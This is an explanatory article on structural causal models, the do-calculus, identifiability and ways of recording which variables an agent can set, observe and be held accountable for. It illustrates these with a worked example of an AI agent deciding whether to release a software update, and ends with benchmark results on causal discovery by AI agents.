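# Agency scopes in causal models: what an agent can set, see and be held responsible for

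## What does a causal model say, and what does it leave out about agents?

A causal model describes mathematically which parts of a system affect which others, and by what rule. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use causal models to predict the effects of actions and to infer causes from data. The approach goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop its modern form.

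Many systems that people describe with causal models contain an agent, meaning a person, organisation or machine that makes choices, such as a doctor who prescribes a drug or an AI program that acts on a company's behalf. To predict or judge an agent's conduct, we need to know which variables it can set, which it can see when it chooses, and which outcomes it is responsible for. The causal dependencies alone do not determine any of this, so agency scopes add the information as lists of variables.

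### Variables, equations and outside factors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the subject with a gas grill. The gas is either connected (1) or not (0), the knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), someone has pressed the igniter (1) or not (0), and there is meat on the grill (1) or not (0). Three equations describe what happens next:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
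- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

When the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is in place, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done, which is also 3. Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these can't be rearranged, because cooking the meat by some other means would not light the flame.

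A structural causal model (SCM) adds chance to this picture. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define an SCM by four ingredients: the variables inside the model (V), the outside factors that affect them (U), one function for each inside variable (F), and a probability distribution over the outside factors, P(U). The function for a variable Vᵢ has the form

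vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes, or "parents", and uᵢ for the outside factors that bear on it. All the randomness enters through U. Once the outside factors have taken their values, the functions fix everything else.

### The graph

A causal graph depicts an SCM. It has a node for every inside variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. The variables you can reach from X by following the arrows forwards are its descendants, also called "downstream" of X. Modellers usually require that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller has included. For example, an arrow from the knob to the flame would be correct in a model that left out the gas level.

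The graph contains less information than the equations, sometimes much less. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where recovery depends on the patient's age U, spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and on a choice between two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ΔX, where Δ is some positive number, so treatment 0 is better. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes treatment 1 better without changing any arrows, so the graph alone can't show which treatment to prefer. An arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. The graph's firm claims are its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct influence.

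The same clinic illustrates confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. In the clinic, age affects both recovery and treatment. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, and nobody in the oldest fifth recovers under either treatment. With Δ = 0.2, the recovery rate in the clinic's records would therefore be zero for treatment 0 and 25% for treatment 1, although treatment 0 is the better drug. When a confounder is not one of the model's variables, modellers mark it with a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects.

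### A release decision

A small example will serve from here on. A company runs an online service on software that it buys from a vendor. The vendor sends an update, an automatic test checks it, and an AI agent working for the company decides whether to release it to customers. Four variables describe the case, each of them 0 or 1:

- L is a hidden defect in the update. It is present (L = 1) with probability 0.1.
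- T is the test alarm. It goes off (T = 1) with probability 0.8 if there is a defect and 0.1 if there is none.
- D is the decision. D = 1 means that the update goes out, and D = 0 means that it does not.
- F is an outage. It happens exactly when L and D are both 1.

As an SCM, with outside factors U_L, U_T and U_D that are independent of one another and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the example reads:

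- L = 1 if U_L < 0.1, and otherwise 0
- T = 1 if U_T < 0.1 + 0.7L, and otherwise 0
- D = f_D(T, U_D)
- F = L × D

The function f_D is the rule by which someone or something turns the alarm T into a decision D, and the example does not specify it. The graph consists of the chain L → T → D → F and a direct arrow L → F. The defect L is a confounder of the decision and the outage F, because it affects the outage directly and the decision through the alarm.

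Of 1,000 typical updates, 100 have the defect, and the alarm goes off for 80 of those. It also goes off for 90 of the 900 sound ones, so more than half of the 170 alarms are false.

The graph also shows which variables carry information about which others, by a method called d-separation. In the chain L → T → D, defects make alarms more likely and alarms affect the decision, so L and D will normally be correlated across all 1,000 updates. Now take only the 170 updates with an alarm, and suppose the agent releases half of them by tossing a coin. On average, 40 of the 85 it releases have the defect, and so do 40 of the 85 it holds back. Once T is known, D gives no further information about L, because conditioning on T blocks the path. The same thing happens when the middle node is a common cause of the other two. A node where two arrows meet, as the arrows from L and D do at F, is called a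 collider, and it blocks the path until somebody observes it. Among updates that led to no outage, any that was released must be sound, while one that was held back may still have the defect, so D carries information about L once F is observed. *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* (Hitchcock 2010) gives the general rule. A set Z of observed variables separates X from Y if every path between them contains either a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. X and Y are then independent given Z.

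### What the four arrows leave open

The model does not identify who sets D. The equation for D could describe an AI agent, a human release manager or a ten-line script that blocks every update that raises an alarm, and the graph would be the same in each case. The arrow from T to D means that the decision may vary with the alarm. It does not show who sees T, including whether the vendor gets a copy of the test result, or whether the decision-maker could also have read the vendor's change log. The graph shows that an outage (F) requires both a defect and a release, but not who has to compensate the customers.

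Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic in which the physician controls the equation for treatment and the patient's biology controls the equation for recovery. They point out that a learning system watching from outside can treat both as part of its environment. The model uses the same notation for a choice and for a biological process.

The missing information has to come from somewhere else. It helps to sort it into four lists, each drawn up for one particular party:

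- The **intervention scope** contains the variables that the party can set directly.
- The **influence scope** contains the variables that can change as a result, all of them downstream of what it sets.
- The **observation scope** contains the variables whose values it can use when it decides.
- The **accountability scope** contains the outcomes that it has to answer for.

These four names are labels of convenience. The established technical term is "policy scope", or "mixed policy scope", which goes back to Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 conference paper, *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*. A policy scope lists the variables that a policy sets, each paired with the variables the policy takes into account when setting it, so it covers both intervention and observation. Lee and Bareinboim specify which variables can be intervened on and which may serve as context in addition to the graph,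 rather than trying to derive them from it.

Zhang and Bareinboim's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* applies the term "scope" to combination therapy, where it covers what physicians can observe and which treatments they should give. *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) uses it for an agent that chooses a scope again in every round of an experiment. The definition covers only what a policy sets and what it uses, so it does not include accountability.

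Filling in the four lists for the release example requires a few more facts. Suppose that the company can overrule the AI agent and that its staff see the same alarm. Suppose that the vendor finishes its work before the test runs, that its contract makes it liable for defects, and that the company has promised its customers a working service.

| Party | Intervention scope | Influence scope | Observation scope | Accountability scope |
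|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | D | F | T | None |
| Software vendor | L, by writing or rewriting the code | T, D, F | None of the four | L, to the company |
| Company | D, by overruling the agent | F | T | F, to its customers |

The vendor has an entry under intervention because it is the only party in the example that can change the code. Nobody there decides to include a defect, though, and 0.1 is the defect rate that its normal practice produces.

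Only the influence column follows from the graph, and only after someone has filled in the intervention column. Following the arrows from what a party sets gives an upper limit on its influence, since releasing a sound update has no effect on F. The graph also limits observation, because the outage comes after the release and nobody can use F in choosing D. It doesn't determine which earlier variables the agent observes. L comes before D and could in principle inform the decision, but it is outside the agent's observation scope because the defect is hidden in practice.

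The accountability column is the least connected to the SCM's arrows. The AI agent and the company have the same entries in the first three columns and differ only in accountability, because of a promise to customers. Rewriting that promise would change the accountability column without changing the SCM.

An agent's position affects the model only through the choice of what to leave outside it. A physician who cannot read a patient's DNA has to treat it as an outside factor, while a colleague with access to a sequencing laboratory can include it as an ordinary variable. Bareinboim and colleagues call this division between inside and outside variables "agent-specific", and they do not think either physician has the one right view. So two parties may draw different graphs of the same situation, as well as have different scopes within a shared graph.

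### Why an agent fits awkwardly into an SCM

An SCM describes a system in isolation. Its equations describe how the system works internally, and outside factors are chance events that don't depend on the system. An action is represented as an intervention, written do(X = x), which replaces the equation for X with a fixed value set from outside. This works well for an experimenter who assigns treatments by coin toss, but less well for an agent that observes the system before deciding how to intervene. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the agent being outside the modelled system while choosing its interventions based on the system's state.

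Their example is a heated room. In the graph, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature, and there is no arrow between them, so on the graph alone they should be independent. But in the data, the room is always warm and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. The obvious explanation is that somebody turns the heater on when the room would otherwise be cold, but the graph does not represent that person.

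One repair is to treat the person as an outside factor and have the heater come on by chance as often as the weather is cold. The heater then runs on the right number of days, but regardless of which days are cold. Another repair is to add the person's intention as an ordinary variable, with an arrow from the temperature to the intention and another from the intention to the heater. The heater already affects the temperature, so the arrows now form a loop, which standard SCMs do not allow. Compagno and Zennaro also object that this second repair turns the agent into one more mechanism, so the model no longer distinguishes what the system does when left alone from what someone makes it do.

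The loop is the less serious of these two problems. It arises because a single variable stands for the temperature both before and after the heater comes on, and using a separate variable for each moment removes it. This requires more variables and repeated measurements, and Compagno and Zennaro think that the second objection still applies, since such a model builds in one fixed way of acting. They propose keeping two copies of the system, one for what would happen if the agent did nothing and one for what happens when it acts, and letting the action depend on the first copy. They assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, which is plausible for a heater, but they accept that more complicated systems would require a weaker assumption.

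The release example avoids the loop because the alarm comes before the decision and the outage comes after it, but the rest of the difficulty remains. If the agent holds an update back, its reason is presumably the outage it expects, yet the model has no arrow from F to D and could not have one. The equations for L, T and F describe how the code, the test and the service behave, but D has no equation until the agent, or whoever configured it, settles on a rule.

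## How does doing differ from seeing?

Suppose that the company's engineers decided on releases before the AI agent took over. They released 90% of the updates that passed the test and 10% of those that raised an alarm, and the company logged every alarm, decision and outage. The engineers' habit supplies the missing equation for D:

D = 1 if U_D < 0.9 − 0.8T, and otherwise 0

Of 1,000 typical updates, 830 pass the test. The engineers release 747 of these, and 18 of the 747 have the defect. They also release 17 of the 170 updates that raise an alarm, and 8 of the 17 have the defect. The logs therefore contain 764 releases and 26 outages, an outage rate of about 3.4%.

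Now the company considers an agent that releases every update regardless of the test. A manager who looked up the outage rate among past releases would expect 3.4%. The agent's rate would be 10%, because one update in ten has the defect. Past releases were safer because the engineers held back most of the updates that raised an alarm.

### Replacing an equation

The 3.4% is P(F = 1 | D = 1), the probability of an outage given that we see an update go out. To get it, we condition on D = 1, which means we keep only the logged cases in which an update went out and leave all the equations as they are.

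The 10% comes from an intervention, do(D = 1), which replaces the engineers' equation for D with D = 1 and leaves the equations for L, T and F unchanged.

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines P(F = 1 | do(D = 1)) as the probability of F = 1 in this altered model. In the graph, the arrow from T to D disappears and the other three stay. The alarm goes off as often as before, but it no longer affects the release.

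Bareinboim and colleagues define an intervention more generally, as replacing the old equation with a rule. The rule may use any variables that the agent observes before it acts, and the simplest rule is a constant. Handing the release decision from the engineers to an AI agent is therefore an intervention, whatever rule the agent follows. The definition also covers variables that nobody can set in practice, but it does not address agents that treat their own actions as evidence.

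The difference between 3.4% and 10% comes down to one factor in a product. Before any intervention, the probability of a full set of values is

P(l, t, d, f) = P(l) × P(t | l) × P(d | t) × P(f | l, d).

The intervention removes the factor for D, because D no longer depends on anything:

P(l, t, f | do(D = 1)) = P(l) × P(t | l) × P(f | l, D = 1).

After do(X = x), the probability of any set of values with X = x is the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X, and all other sets have probability zero. Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, call this a truncated factorisation. In the release example, only defective updates cause outages, so the probability of an outage after do(release) is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10, where 0.2 and 0.8 are the chances that the test misses or catches a defect. Conditioning on release instead keeps the engineers' release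 rates, 0.9 and 0.1, in the product and divides by the share of updates they released, so the probability is (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1)/0.764, or 3.4%.

### How far apart the two can be

Seeing and doing give the same answer when the variable has no causes in the model. This is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. Lemberger and Oblin describe a randomised trial as a coin toss that removes the arrows into the treatment, as the do-operator does in a model. If the engineers had decided on releases by tossing a coin, the outage rate among their releases would have been 10%.

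Without randomisation, the observed rates can rank two actions in the wrong order. In the clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the recorded cure rate is higher for treatment 1. But with Δ = 0.2, giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients, while giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 20%.

In another example, a shop manager decides each day whether to order stock. Unrecorded operating errors affect both the order and the day's profit. On days when the shelves are empty and the manager orders nothing, the shop makes a profit 10% of the time. If a program took over and ordered nothing on empty-shelf days, the shop would make a profit on 82% of them. Programmers often describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the probability of each next state and the expected reward for every state and action. This format doesn't show whether the numbers came from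 watching the manager or from placing orders, and a program that learned them from watching the manager would misjudge the effects of its own actions.

### Recovering the 10% from the logs

The company doesn't have to release every update to find out what would happen. It can identify the effect from the graph and the engineers' logs, using the back-door criterion. A back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. According to Lemberger and Oblin, a set of recorded variables Z is enough to identify the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

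- No variable in Z is a descendant of X.
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The only back-door path from D to F is D ← T ← L → F, and T blocks it. T also comes before D, so it meets both conditions. The logs give an outage rate of 18/747 = 0.0241 for releases that passed the test, and 8/17 = 0.4706 for releases after an alarm. Weighting these by how often each test result occurs among all updates gives

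0.83 × 0.0241 + 0.17 × 0.4706 = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

The adjustment corrects for how the engineers selected updates to release. Alarms preceded only 2% of their releases but occur for 17% of all updates, so the formula gives alarm cases more weight than they have in the release log.

Most of the answer therefore depends on 17 releases in every 1,000 updates. If the engineers had never released anything after an alarm, the logs would contain no outage rate for such releases, and the company could not use the formula. The calculation also assumes, as the graph does, that defects affect decisions only through the alarm. If the engineers had also read the vendor's change log and held back updates that looked carelessly written, the company would have to adjust for that information as well.

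The same graph fits a company, described by Lemberger and Oblin, that sends loyalty offers to customers who seem likely to leave. A customer's private intention to leave affects their behaviour on the website, which determines whether they get an offer. Both the intention and the offer affect whether they cancel. Comparing customers who got an offer with those who didn't would be misleading, but the company can adjust for the recorded behaviour, as the software company adjusts for the alarm.

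### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door criterion doesn't cover every case. In 1995 Pearl published a more general method, the do-calculus, which consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. If the rules can turn such an expression into one without the do-operator, ordinary observations are enough to calculate its value.

In each rule, Y is the outcome, X is what somebody has already set, W is what somebody has observed, and Z is the variable in question. Each of these can be a set of variables, and X or W may be empty. To check a rule's condition, we delete certain arrows from the graph and then test for d-separation.

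**Rule 1** lets us ignore an observation of Z if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. In that case, P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). For example, once we know whether a released update has the defect, the alarm doesn't help us predict whether there will be an outage.

Rule 2 of the do-calculus lets us replace doing with seeing: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths, so this condition is a test for confounding. For example, among updates with the same test result, the outage rate is the same whether we force a release or merely see one.

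Under **Rule 3**, we may ignore the action do(z), so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph after we remove the arrows into X and into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. For example, forcing a release does not change whether the alarm went off beforehand.

The clause about ancestors in Rule 3 keeps us from wrongly ignoring an intervention. Suppose someone rigs the test so that the alarm always sounds. Releases then carry no information about defects, and 10% of released updates have a defect, compared with 3.4% in the ordinary logs. So once we have observed a release, we can't ignore the rigging, even though it doesn't change the code. Because the alarm is an ancestor of the release, Rule 3 keeps the arrow from L to T in the graph, and this arrow prevents the rule from applying.

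The rules also yield the back-door formula for the release example. Ordinary probability allows us to split the cases by test result:

P(f | do(d)) = Σ_t P(f | do(d), t) P(t | do(d)).

Rule 2 turns P(f | do(d), t) into P(f | d, t), because T blocks the only back-door path. Rule 3 turns P(t | do(d)) into P(t), because the decision does not affect the alarm. The result is Σ_t P(f | d, t) P(t), which contains no do-operator.

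### Why the rules are enough

Pearl proved in 1995 that the rules are correct and conjectured that they are also complete, meaning they can identify every effect that the graph and the observational data determine. Two teams, one of them Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, independently proved the conjecture in 2006. The pair then extended their proof to effects within an observed subgroup, such as updates with a given test result, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006).

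Huang and Valtorta gave the other proof in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). They had already proved that their algorithm, given a graph, returns a formula for every identifiable effect and otherwise reports that no formula exists. They then showed that Rules 2 and 3, together with ordinary probability, can reproduce every step of the algorithm. Rule 1 is redundant, since we can use Rule 2 to replace an observation with an action and then Rule 3 to drop the action.

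Because the rules of do-calculus are complete, observational data cannot identify an effect if no sequence of the rules removes the do-operator, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains. Huang and Valtorta's algorithm decides whether an effect is identifiable for any given graph, although Lemberger and Oblin write that there is no general rule for deciding this. Someone working by hand still gets no guidance from the three rules about which to try next.

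### What the analyst can see

Suppose an outside auditor receives the same logs without the alarm column. The engineers saw every alarm when they decided, but the auditor sees only D and F. The auditor has neither T nor L to block the back-door path, so Rule 2 doesn't apply. Rule 3 doesn't apply either, because releases do affect outages. The auditor therefore can't identify the effect of D on F.

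A second company with a useless test could give the auditor the same records. Its alarms have nothing to do with defects, only 3.4% of its updates have the defect, and its engineers release 76.4% of updates at random. Out of 1,000 updates, this company also has 764 releases and 26 outages. The graph fits both companies, since an arrow may stand for an influence of zero. Yet releasing everything would cause outages 10% of the time at the first company and 3.4% of the time at the second. The auditor therefore can't calculate from the records which answer is right. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data must also agree on the effect.

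The auditor can still narrow the answer down. Of every 1,000 updates, the engineers held back 236, and the auditor does not know how many of those were defective. Releasing everything would cause 26 outages if none of the held-back updates were defective and 262 if all were, so the outage rate would be between 2.6% and 26.2%. A longer log with the same columns would not narrow this range, because it would still not record whether the held-back updates were defective.

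This suggests that logs should record everything the decision-maker used. Lemberger and Oblin show that an analyst can always identify the effect of an action by adjusting for its direct causes, if they have been measured. The direct causes of a decision are whatever the decision-maker took into account, so an analyst who has records of all of them can work out the decision's effect, provided that each choice sometimes occurred in each situation.

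Sometimes a different variable can fill the gap. Suppose that the auditor's records show whether each update actually reached the servers, R. Suppose also that random mix-ups sometimes install an update that the engineers held back, or stop one that they released. If D affects F only through R, the auditor can use what Lemberger and Oblin call the front-door criterion:

P(f | do(d)) = Σ_r P(r | d) Σ_d′ P(f | r, d′) P(d′).

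The inner sum averages over both of the engineers' decisions, written d′. The accidental installations provide the missing number, which is how often the held-back updates would have caused an outage.

An analyst may also have data on all the relevant variables but no single table that contains them all. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that the three rules are not complete for data of this kind. In its example, a hidden factor affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects Y. The analyst has one table for X and Z, another for X and Y, and a third for Z and W, and wants to know how W and Y vary together. The tables determine the answer, which the analyst can find by solving a set of linear equations.

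The three rules and ordinary probability can produce only formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide the numbers in the tables. Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula of this kind is correct in every model. In the models they use for the proof, the correlation between W and Y equals the correlation between X and Y times the correlation between Z and W, divided by the correlation between X and Z. When X and Z are uncorrelated, this formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is that W and Y are uncorrelated too. The 2006 proofs remain valid because they assume that the analyst has a single table with all the observed variables.

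### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

| Level | Activity | Question about the updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | How often did past releases lead to an outage? |
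| 2. Intervention | Doing | How often would outages happen if the agent released everything? |
| 3. Counterfactuals | Imagining | Would yesterday's outage have happened if the agent had held the update back? |

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states this mathematically for the first two levels. Without causal assumptions, observed probabilities never determine all the effects of interventions. The back-door calculation could use level 1 information to answer a level 2 question only because the graph supplied such assumptions.

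Level 3 concerns a particular case in which we already know what happened. Its typical expression is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. To answer the question about yesterday's outage, we first infer what we can about the outside factors from the outcome. An outage means that the update had the defect, so U_L was below 0.1. Keeping U_L unchanged, we replace the equation for D with D = 0 and recalculate F, which gives 0, so the outage would not have happened.

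Whether an agent's action caused a particular outcome is a level 3 question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts "What if I had acted differently?" at this level, as well as whether the aspirin stopped a headache. An investigator who wants to blame an outage on a particular release has to ask such a question, but a contract can make a company liable for every outage without anyone asking one.

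Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a release was to blame for an outage. Two hypothetical online services each have outages after 10% of the updates they release and 10% of those they hold back. At the first, power cuts cause all the outages and the updates make no difference. At the second, one update in ten crashes the service if released, and a different one in ten contains an urgent repair without which the service crashes. Randomised releases would give the same results at both. But when an outage follows a release, holding the update back would have changed nothing at the first service and would have prevented the outage at the second. An investigator would need to know how the service works, as well as the experimental results, to tell whether the release was to blame.

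## How can a graph record what an agent may set and see?

In the release example, the lists of what each party can set and see have so far been separate from the graph. Decision analysts, statisticians and computer scientists have developed several notations for recording this information in the model.

### Decision nodes and information links

Influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1984, show a decision problem as a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the variables the agent sets, utility nodes measure what it is trying to achieve, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

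The other arrows in an influence diagram don't have to be causal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the name "causal influence diagram" (CID) for a diagram in which every arrow is causal. One of its examples is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the program can't measure, so its only information link comes from a step counter.

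The release example needs a utility node to become a CID, because none of its four variables shows what the agent is trying to achieve. The new node, B, represents the company's benefit. It has arrows from D and F, since the company gains when an update goes out and loses when there is an outage. If B depended on F alone, releasing nothing would be an optimal policy. D becomes a decision node, and L, T and F are chance nodes. The arrow from T to D becomes an information link, which modellers often draw as a dotted line. L has no link to D because the agent can't see the defect.

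A CID gives probabilities for every node except the decisions. This makes it easy to change what the agent sees, as Everitt and colleagues do when they study agents' incentives. In the example, adding an information link from L to D lets the agent see defects, and the rest of the model can stay the same. A link from F to D would create a loop, so the agent can't observe the outage before it decides.

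### Regime indicators

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds a node to the graph to show whether anyone is intervening on a variable. This "regime indicator" is idle when the variable follows its usual causes, and otherwise gives the value somebody sets the variable to. In the release example, the indicator for D is σ_D, with an arrow from σ_D to D. When σ_D is idle, the engineers decide as they always have. When σ_D = 1, every update goes out, as under do(D = 1). The indicator has no probability distribution, because it labels the situation under discussion and is not a chance event.

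Since the indicator is a node in the graph, we can use d-separation to check whether seeing and doing give the same answer. D is a collider on the path σ_D → D ← T ← L → F, so observing D opens the path. The outage rate among released updates may therefore depend on whether somebody forced the releases. Here, the rate is 3.4% when σ_D is idle and 10% when σ_D = 1. Observing T as well blocks the path, so the outage rate among releases that passed the test is 2.4% whether or not somebody forced them.

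Dawid holds that the graph's causal content consists entirely of independence statements of this kind, and that an arrow's direction does not by itself show what causes what. If σ_D is the only indicator, the arrow from L to T does not mean that defects set off alarms. The graph would be equally correct if a third factor, such as rushed programming, produced both the defects and the alarms.

Indicators also show which interventions an analysis is about. Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, notes that users of causal graphs typically assume that somebody could intervene on any variable, as if every node had an indicator. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) attaches indicators only to variables with well-defined interventions.

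An intervention indicator can represent an intervention that nobody has carried out. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a trial in which researchers encourage a random group of students to study, then record each student's hours of study and test score. The researchers assign only the encouragement, but the indicator belongs on the hours of study because they want to know how setting those hours would affect the score.

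### Mixed policy scopes

A CID fixes which variables the agent sets and which it sees. Lee and Bareinboim wanted to compare different answers to both questions within one graph. Their definition starts from a causal graph with a reward variable Y, a set X* of variables that the agent can intervene on, and a set C* of variables that it can use as context. Neither set contains Y. A mixed policy scope is a collection of pairs ⟨X, C_X⟩ of a variable to set and its context, and it has to meet two conditions:

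- Each X belongs to X*, and each C_X is a subset of C* that does not contain X itself.
- The graph has no cycles after we delete all arrows into each X and draw a new arrow to X from every variable in C_X.

In the release example, Y is the benefit B, X* contains only D, and C* contains only T. This allows three scopes:

- { } leaves the decision to the engineers.
- {⟨D, { }⟩} sets D without looking at anything.
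- {⟨D, {T}⟩} sets D after looking at the alarm.

If a modeller also put F into C* by mistake, the ban on cycles would still exclude the pair ⟨D, {F}⟩, because the graph already has an arrow from D to F. The ban also prevents two decisions from depending on each other.

The number of scopes grows quickly. Lee and Bareinboim give an example with two variables to set, X₁ and X₂, and two possible contexts, C and X₁. The agent can leave X₁ alone, set it blindly or set it after seeing C. It can leave X₂ alone, set it blindly or set it after seeing C, X₁ or both. Three options for X₁ and five for X₂ make 15 scopes. Bareinboim and colleagues treat the search for a good scope as its own learning task, which they call mixed policy learning.

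The empty scope has no counterpart in a CID, where the agent must supply a rule for every decision node. The engineers used only the alarm, so an agent that sees only the alarm could copy their rule. But if the engineers had also read the vendor's change log, no rule based on the alarm alone could reproduce their decisions. Leaving D to the engineers would then be a separate option, and sometimes a better one, since Lee and Bareinboim show that an agent can do worse by setting and observing everything it can.

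### From a scope to a working model

A scope lists the inputs to a decision but not the rule that uses them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal influence model (SCIM) as an SCM with utility nodes in which the decisions have no equations yet. In the release example, the missing equation is f_D, and choosing a policy supplies it. If the agent releases an update exactly when it passes the test, the equation is D = 1 − T, and the result is an ordinary SCM to which all the usual methods apply. In Lee and Bareinboim's version, the variable may already have an equation, such as the engineers' rule, and the policy replaces it.

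Tian lists four settings for a regime indicator, which in the release example would be:

- idle, so that the engineers' equation stays in place
- a fixed value, such as D = 1
- a rule that responds to observations, such as D = 1 − T
- a random rule, such as releasing everything that passes the test and half of the rest.

An agent that always releases and one that follows D = 1 − T both release an update that passes the test, but they respond differently to changes elsewhere. If somebody disconnects the alarm, so that T is always 0, the first agent's behaviour doesn't change, but the second now releases every update, including those the alarm would have stopped.

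An intervention that fixes a variable's value only removes the arrows into that variable, while one that imposes a rule also adds an arrow from each variable the rule uses. Imposing the rule D = 1 − T removes the arrow from T to D and then adds it back, so the graph looks the same as when the engineers decided, although the equation for D is new.

Predicting the effect of a rule can require more information than predicting the effect of a fixed value. For a fixed value, P(f | do(d)) is enough. For a rule π(d | t), which gives the probability of each decision after each test result, we also need to know how outages and alarms occur together:

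P(f; π) = Σ_t Σ_d π(d | t) P(f, t | do(d)).

The agent chooses the first factor, while the second depends only on how the code, the test and the service behave. In the release example, the engineers' logs supply the second factor, because they include the alarm. Observational data do not always supply it. In Tian's medical-style problem with two successive treatments, they identify the effect of fixing both treatments in advance, but not the effect of adapting the second to an earlier measurement.

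### Limits on choice and memory

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the SCIM to cover restrictions on what agents may do and agents that forget what they have seen. The constraints on each decision can depend on what the agent observes. For example, the company could allow its AI agent to choose either value of D when the test passes but only D = 0 after an alarm. The constraint directly limits what the agent can set, so the modeller doesn't have to represent it as a penalty in the benefit B.

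The models can also have open inputs, which have neither an equation nor a probability distribution. A modeller can connect two models by using the output of one as an open input of the other. A structural causal decision process (SCDP) connects a model to itself in this way, so that values at the end of one round become inputs to the next. It also includes a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count.

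If the vendor's standards rise and fall over the months, past outages help to predict whether the next update has a defect, but only if the agent keeps a record of them. In an SCDP, the record can be a variable that the agent writes at the end of one round and reads in the next. If the modeller leaves this variable out, the agent judges each update by its alarm alone. If the variable can hold only a 0 or a 1, the agent must choose what to record.

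Benthall and Lujan's example is a consumer who can't directly observe how much of their income will last. The consumer decides how to update their estimate of this amount, how much to spend, and how accurately to remember the estimate, with different information for each decision. More accurate memory costs more, as it does for a firm that pays for data storage.

Programmers usually describe problems with hidden information as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) and solve them by assuming that the agent combines all its past observations into an up-to-date belief. Benthall and Lujan drop that assumption and conclude that SCDPs are strictly more expressive than POMDPs. Their conclusion depends on treating the assumption as part of a POMDP, but their formal definition of a POMDP lists states, actions, observations and rewards, not memory.

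### Testing AI agents with limited control

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests how well AI agents work out a causal model when they can set only some of its variables. In a simulated laboratory, a hidden SCM determines how a crystal's properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and its resonance frequency. The agent can experiment on one crystal, and then has to predict the frequency of another that follows the same equations. A program generates a new SCM for each task, so the agent can't rely on memorised facts about real crystals.

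The variables fall into three groups:

- Controllable variables are properties that the agent can both see and adjust on the first crystal.
- Observable-only variables include that crystal's frequency and any properties the agent can't adjust.
- Hidden variables, which appear in some versions of the test, are outside disturbances that the agent can neither see nor adjust.

The frequency of the second crystal is also hidden, since it is the answer. For the AI agent in the release example, D would be controllable, T and F would be observable but not controllable, and L would be hidden.

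An agent has less control over a "controllable" property here than it would in a mixed policy scope. Adjusting the property changes a baseline in its equation, but its usual causes still affect it. Similarly, the company could tell its engineers to be bolder, changing 0.9 to 1 in their equation D = 1 if U_D < 0.9 − 0.8T. They would release more updates but still hold most back after an alarm. The agents' instructions explained how the adjustments worked.

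Yang and colleagues scored both the predicted frequency and the causal graph that the agent proposed. The graph score, called F₁, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent proposes false arrows or misses real ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting on high, got these results on models with six variables:

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Graph score (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 past measurements, no interventions | 92% | 0.47 |
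| 5 past measurements, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 |
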